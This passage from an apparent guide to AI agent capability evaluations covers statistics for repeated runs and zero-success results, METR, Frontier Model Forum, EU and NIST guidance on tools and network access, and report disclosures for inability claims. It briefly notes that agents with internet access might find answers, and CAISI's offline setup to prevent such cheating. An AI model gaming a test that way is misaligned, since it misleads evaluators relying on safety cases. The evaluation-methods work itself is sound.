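and a gap of four tasks would be hard to explain by chance. Five runs of 60 tasks under four conditions come to 1,200 runs, or $2,400 at $2 a run. NAAIMES recommends several trials per task, with the number balanced against the budget and recorded in the test's settings. It also suggests a small trial first, which would catch a broken snapshot before the evaluator has paid for 1,200 runs.

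Five attempts at the same task share whatever makes that task easy or hard, so an evaluator who enters 300 runs into a test meant for 300 independent tasks will get p-values that are too small. A simple remedy is to calculate the agent's success rate on each task under each condition, then compare the number of tasks on which the rate rose with the number on which it fell. More advanced statistical models estimate both the difficulty of each task and the effect of chance. CAISI tried this approach on 22 language models and three sets of questions, and found that the statistical models often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. It did not try them on agents, whose runs are more expensive and usually fewer.

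The evaluator also has to choose how to combine repeated runs. An agent that solves a task 30 percent of the time scores 0.3 if the evaluator averages its attempts. If one success in five attempts is enough, the chance that the task counts as solved is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 percent.

At least one success in five attempts is the more realistic measure if a misuser can easily retry, but the average across attempts is better if an attacker's first failure would trigger an alarm. The evaluator should choose the measure before seeing the results and use it for every condition.

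### What zero successes in 60 tasks proves

Safety cases often rest on tests in which a model solves nothing. Suppose a weaker model attempts the 60 tasks once each with package access and fails them all. Its true success rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 5 percent, the chance of 60 failures in a row would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046,

so such a model would score zero about once in 22 tests. The usual upper bound is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5 percent:

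1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

If the agent fails all 60 tasks, the evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence that its success rate is below about 5 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks approximates this limit (3 ÷ 60 = 0.05).

This bound applies only to the condition the evaluator tested. A model that solves no tasks with package access might still solve ten with a pre-installed toolkit. The bound also assumes that the 60 tasks are a fair sample of those the claim covers. If they are all web attacks, the result is weak evidence of how well the model would analyse malware. A success rate just under 5 percent can still be harmful if an attacker can try many targets, since 100 similar targets could yield nearly five successes.

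If the model fails all five attempts at every task, its average success rate on these 60 tasks is probably below 1 percent. But the bound on its chance of solving a new task from the same source at least once in five attempts remains about 5 percent, because the evaluator still has only 60 examples. An evaluator who split 60 tasks as NAAIMES suggests might keep only 18 for the final score, and zero successes would then give a much weaker bound of about 15 percent.

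A score of zero can also mean that the test is broken. METR advises evaluators to suspect poor elicitation when an agent does badly even on relatively easy tasks, and to run the whole procedure on a reference model to check that its score is about as expected. In the 60-task test, the stronger agent solved 22 tasks with the same snapshot, so the weaker model's zero is unlikely to come from a faulty sandbox. If no model had solved any of the tasks, the evaluator would have much less reason to trust the zero.

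### What current guidance says about tools

METR's guidelines are the most specific about failures like those in the example. METR recommends the best available scaffold and tools, with a command line as a minimum, and divides failures into three groups. Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on every task, real failures have no obvious fix, and trade-offs have a fix that helps on one kind of task but may cause trouble on another. Failures caused by an accidentally strict sandbox or a software library that is no longer available count as spurious. The evaluator can repair the fault and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. If the network in the 60-task test had been closed by mistake, counting the 12 unclear failures as successes would give 27 out of 60, or 45 percent, the highest estimate from the transcripts. The rerun with package access gave 37 percent.

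METR doesn't set a rule on whether the agent should have network access or how packages should reach the sandbox. An evaluator who deliberately blocks network access therefore has to decide whether the resulting failures are spurious. In 2024, METR described its recommendations as informed guesses that it had not yet tried in a full evaluation.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model with internet access and other tools will perform differently on the same test than one without them. It advises evaluators to match their elicitation effort to what relevant adversaries could realistically achieve, given their resources and the alternatives open to them. Tools also change quickly, so a model may fail a test today and pass it with software released next year. The Forum suggests leaving a margin for such improvements, or treating results as valid for a limited time.

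The European Commission states that the chapter of the EU's Code of Practice containing the elicitation duties is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. NAAIMES adds that Appendix 3 of the chapter requires tests to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result comes from what the evaluator meant to measure, and external validity if the result also holds outside the test. A closed sandbox with no tools may be easy to reproduce and still lack external validity, and running the three conditions gives the evaluator direct evidence of whether it does.

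The United States has draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on testing language models and agents. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced these voluntary practices in January 2026 and asked for comments by the end of March. NAAIMES, which was still citing the initial draft in July, refers readers to it for advice on scaffolds and sandbox settings, and notes that it calls elicitation "performance optimisation". According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft treats internet access as an especially consequential choice because models might find the answers. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), a public response, says the draft also covers limits on tokens, time and cost.

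After reviewing how agents had used the internet, CAISI decided to run its coding tests fully offline. In its security tests, it lets agents install packages and access approved sites. This setup is close to the package-access condition in the example, but CAISI adopted it to prevent cheating without lowering scores, and did not compare it with a pre-installed toolkit.

### What a report must disclose

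Readers can't judge a low score without knowing what the agent could install, and published reports often leave this out. CAISI learned only by reading other evaluators' transcripts that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while it had run the benchmark with access. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with STREAM, a set of reporting criteria. None of the reports it examined fully described the elicitation or specified what result would have shown the developer's conclusion to be wrong.

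A report that supports an inability claim should include:

- the misuser the test represents, and any tools that person could get but the test left out
- the model version and provider, the reasoning setting, and whether the developer's safeguards were on
- the software in the sandbox, the hardware and the agent's user rights
- the network policy, including permitted hosts, the date of any snapshot, and any tools that run outside the sandbox, such as web search
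- what the prompt told the agent about tools and the network
- the limits on tokens, steps, time and cost, and how much of them agents spent on installation
- the number of tasks and of runs per task, how the evaluator combined the runs, and which tasks served for tuning
- the score under each condition, with the number of tasks gained and lost and the statistical uncertainty
- the failures in which the agent lacked a tool, how the evaluator counted them, and any runs the evaluator repeated or excluded
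- the result that would have changed the conclusion, and when the test needs repeating

When evaluators can't publish transcripts, CAISI suggests they at least share the settings and explain how they reviewed the runs. METR also wants them to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. An evaluator who has seen 12 failures caused by a missing tool on a closed network could not honestly make that declaration. METR proposes checking such declarations later by asking another team to try to beat the score.

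For an inability claim, evaluators should report the highest score that the chosen misuser could reproduce. In the example that is 26 out of 60, or 43 percent, because a security undergraduate could install the whole toolkit by hand. If the safety case requires a score below 35 percent, the model doesn't meet the requirement, even though the evaluator can't show that pre-installation helped.

The table assumes that all the conditions use the same tasks and limits.

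| Result | What the evaluator can claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Low score with no added tools, and no other condition tested | The model does badly on these tasks without tools | Whether it could do them on an ordinary computer |
| Low scores under every condition, including named tools, and the transcripts show that the tools worked | The model rarely solves tasks like these with the listed tools; for zero in 60, the limit is about 5 percent in each condition | Other tasks, tools not on the list, and tools released later |
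| Package access clearly beats no added tools, and the toolkit adds at most a small, precisely measured gain | Package access is enough for this model on these tasks | Weaker models and other fields |
| The toolkit scores higher than package access, but chance could explain the gap | Nothing yet about whether pre-installation helps | Whether more tasks or more runs would show an effect |
| The toolkit clearly beats package access, and naming the tool closes the gap | The agent can install the tools but often doesn't think of them | Whether the name also gave away part of the answer |
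| The toolkit clearly beats package access, and naming the tool doesn't close the gap | The agent has trouble setting up the tools within its limits | Whether a larger budget would be enough; the transcripts may show this |
| Package access clearly beats the toolkit | The higher score is the better estimate of ability | What is wrong with the toolkit image, such as a broken program or a conflict between versions |
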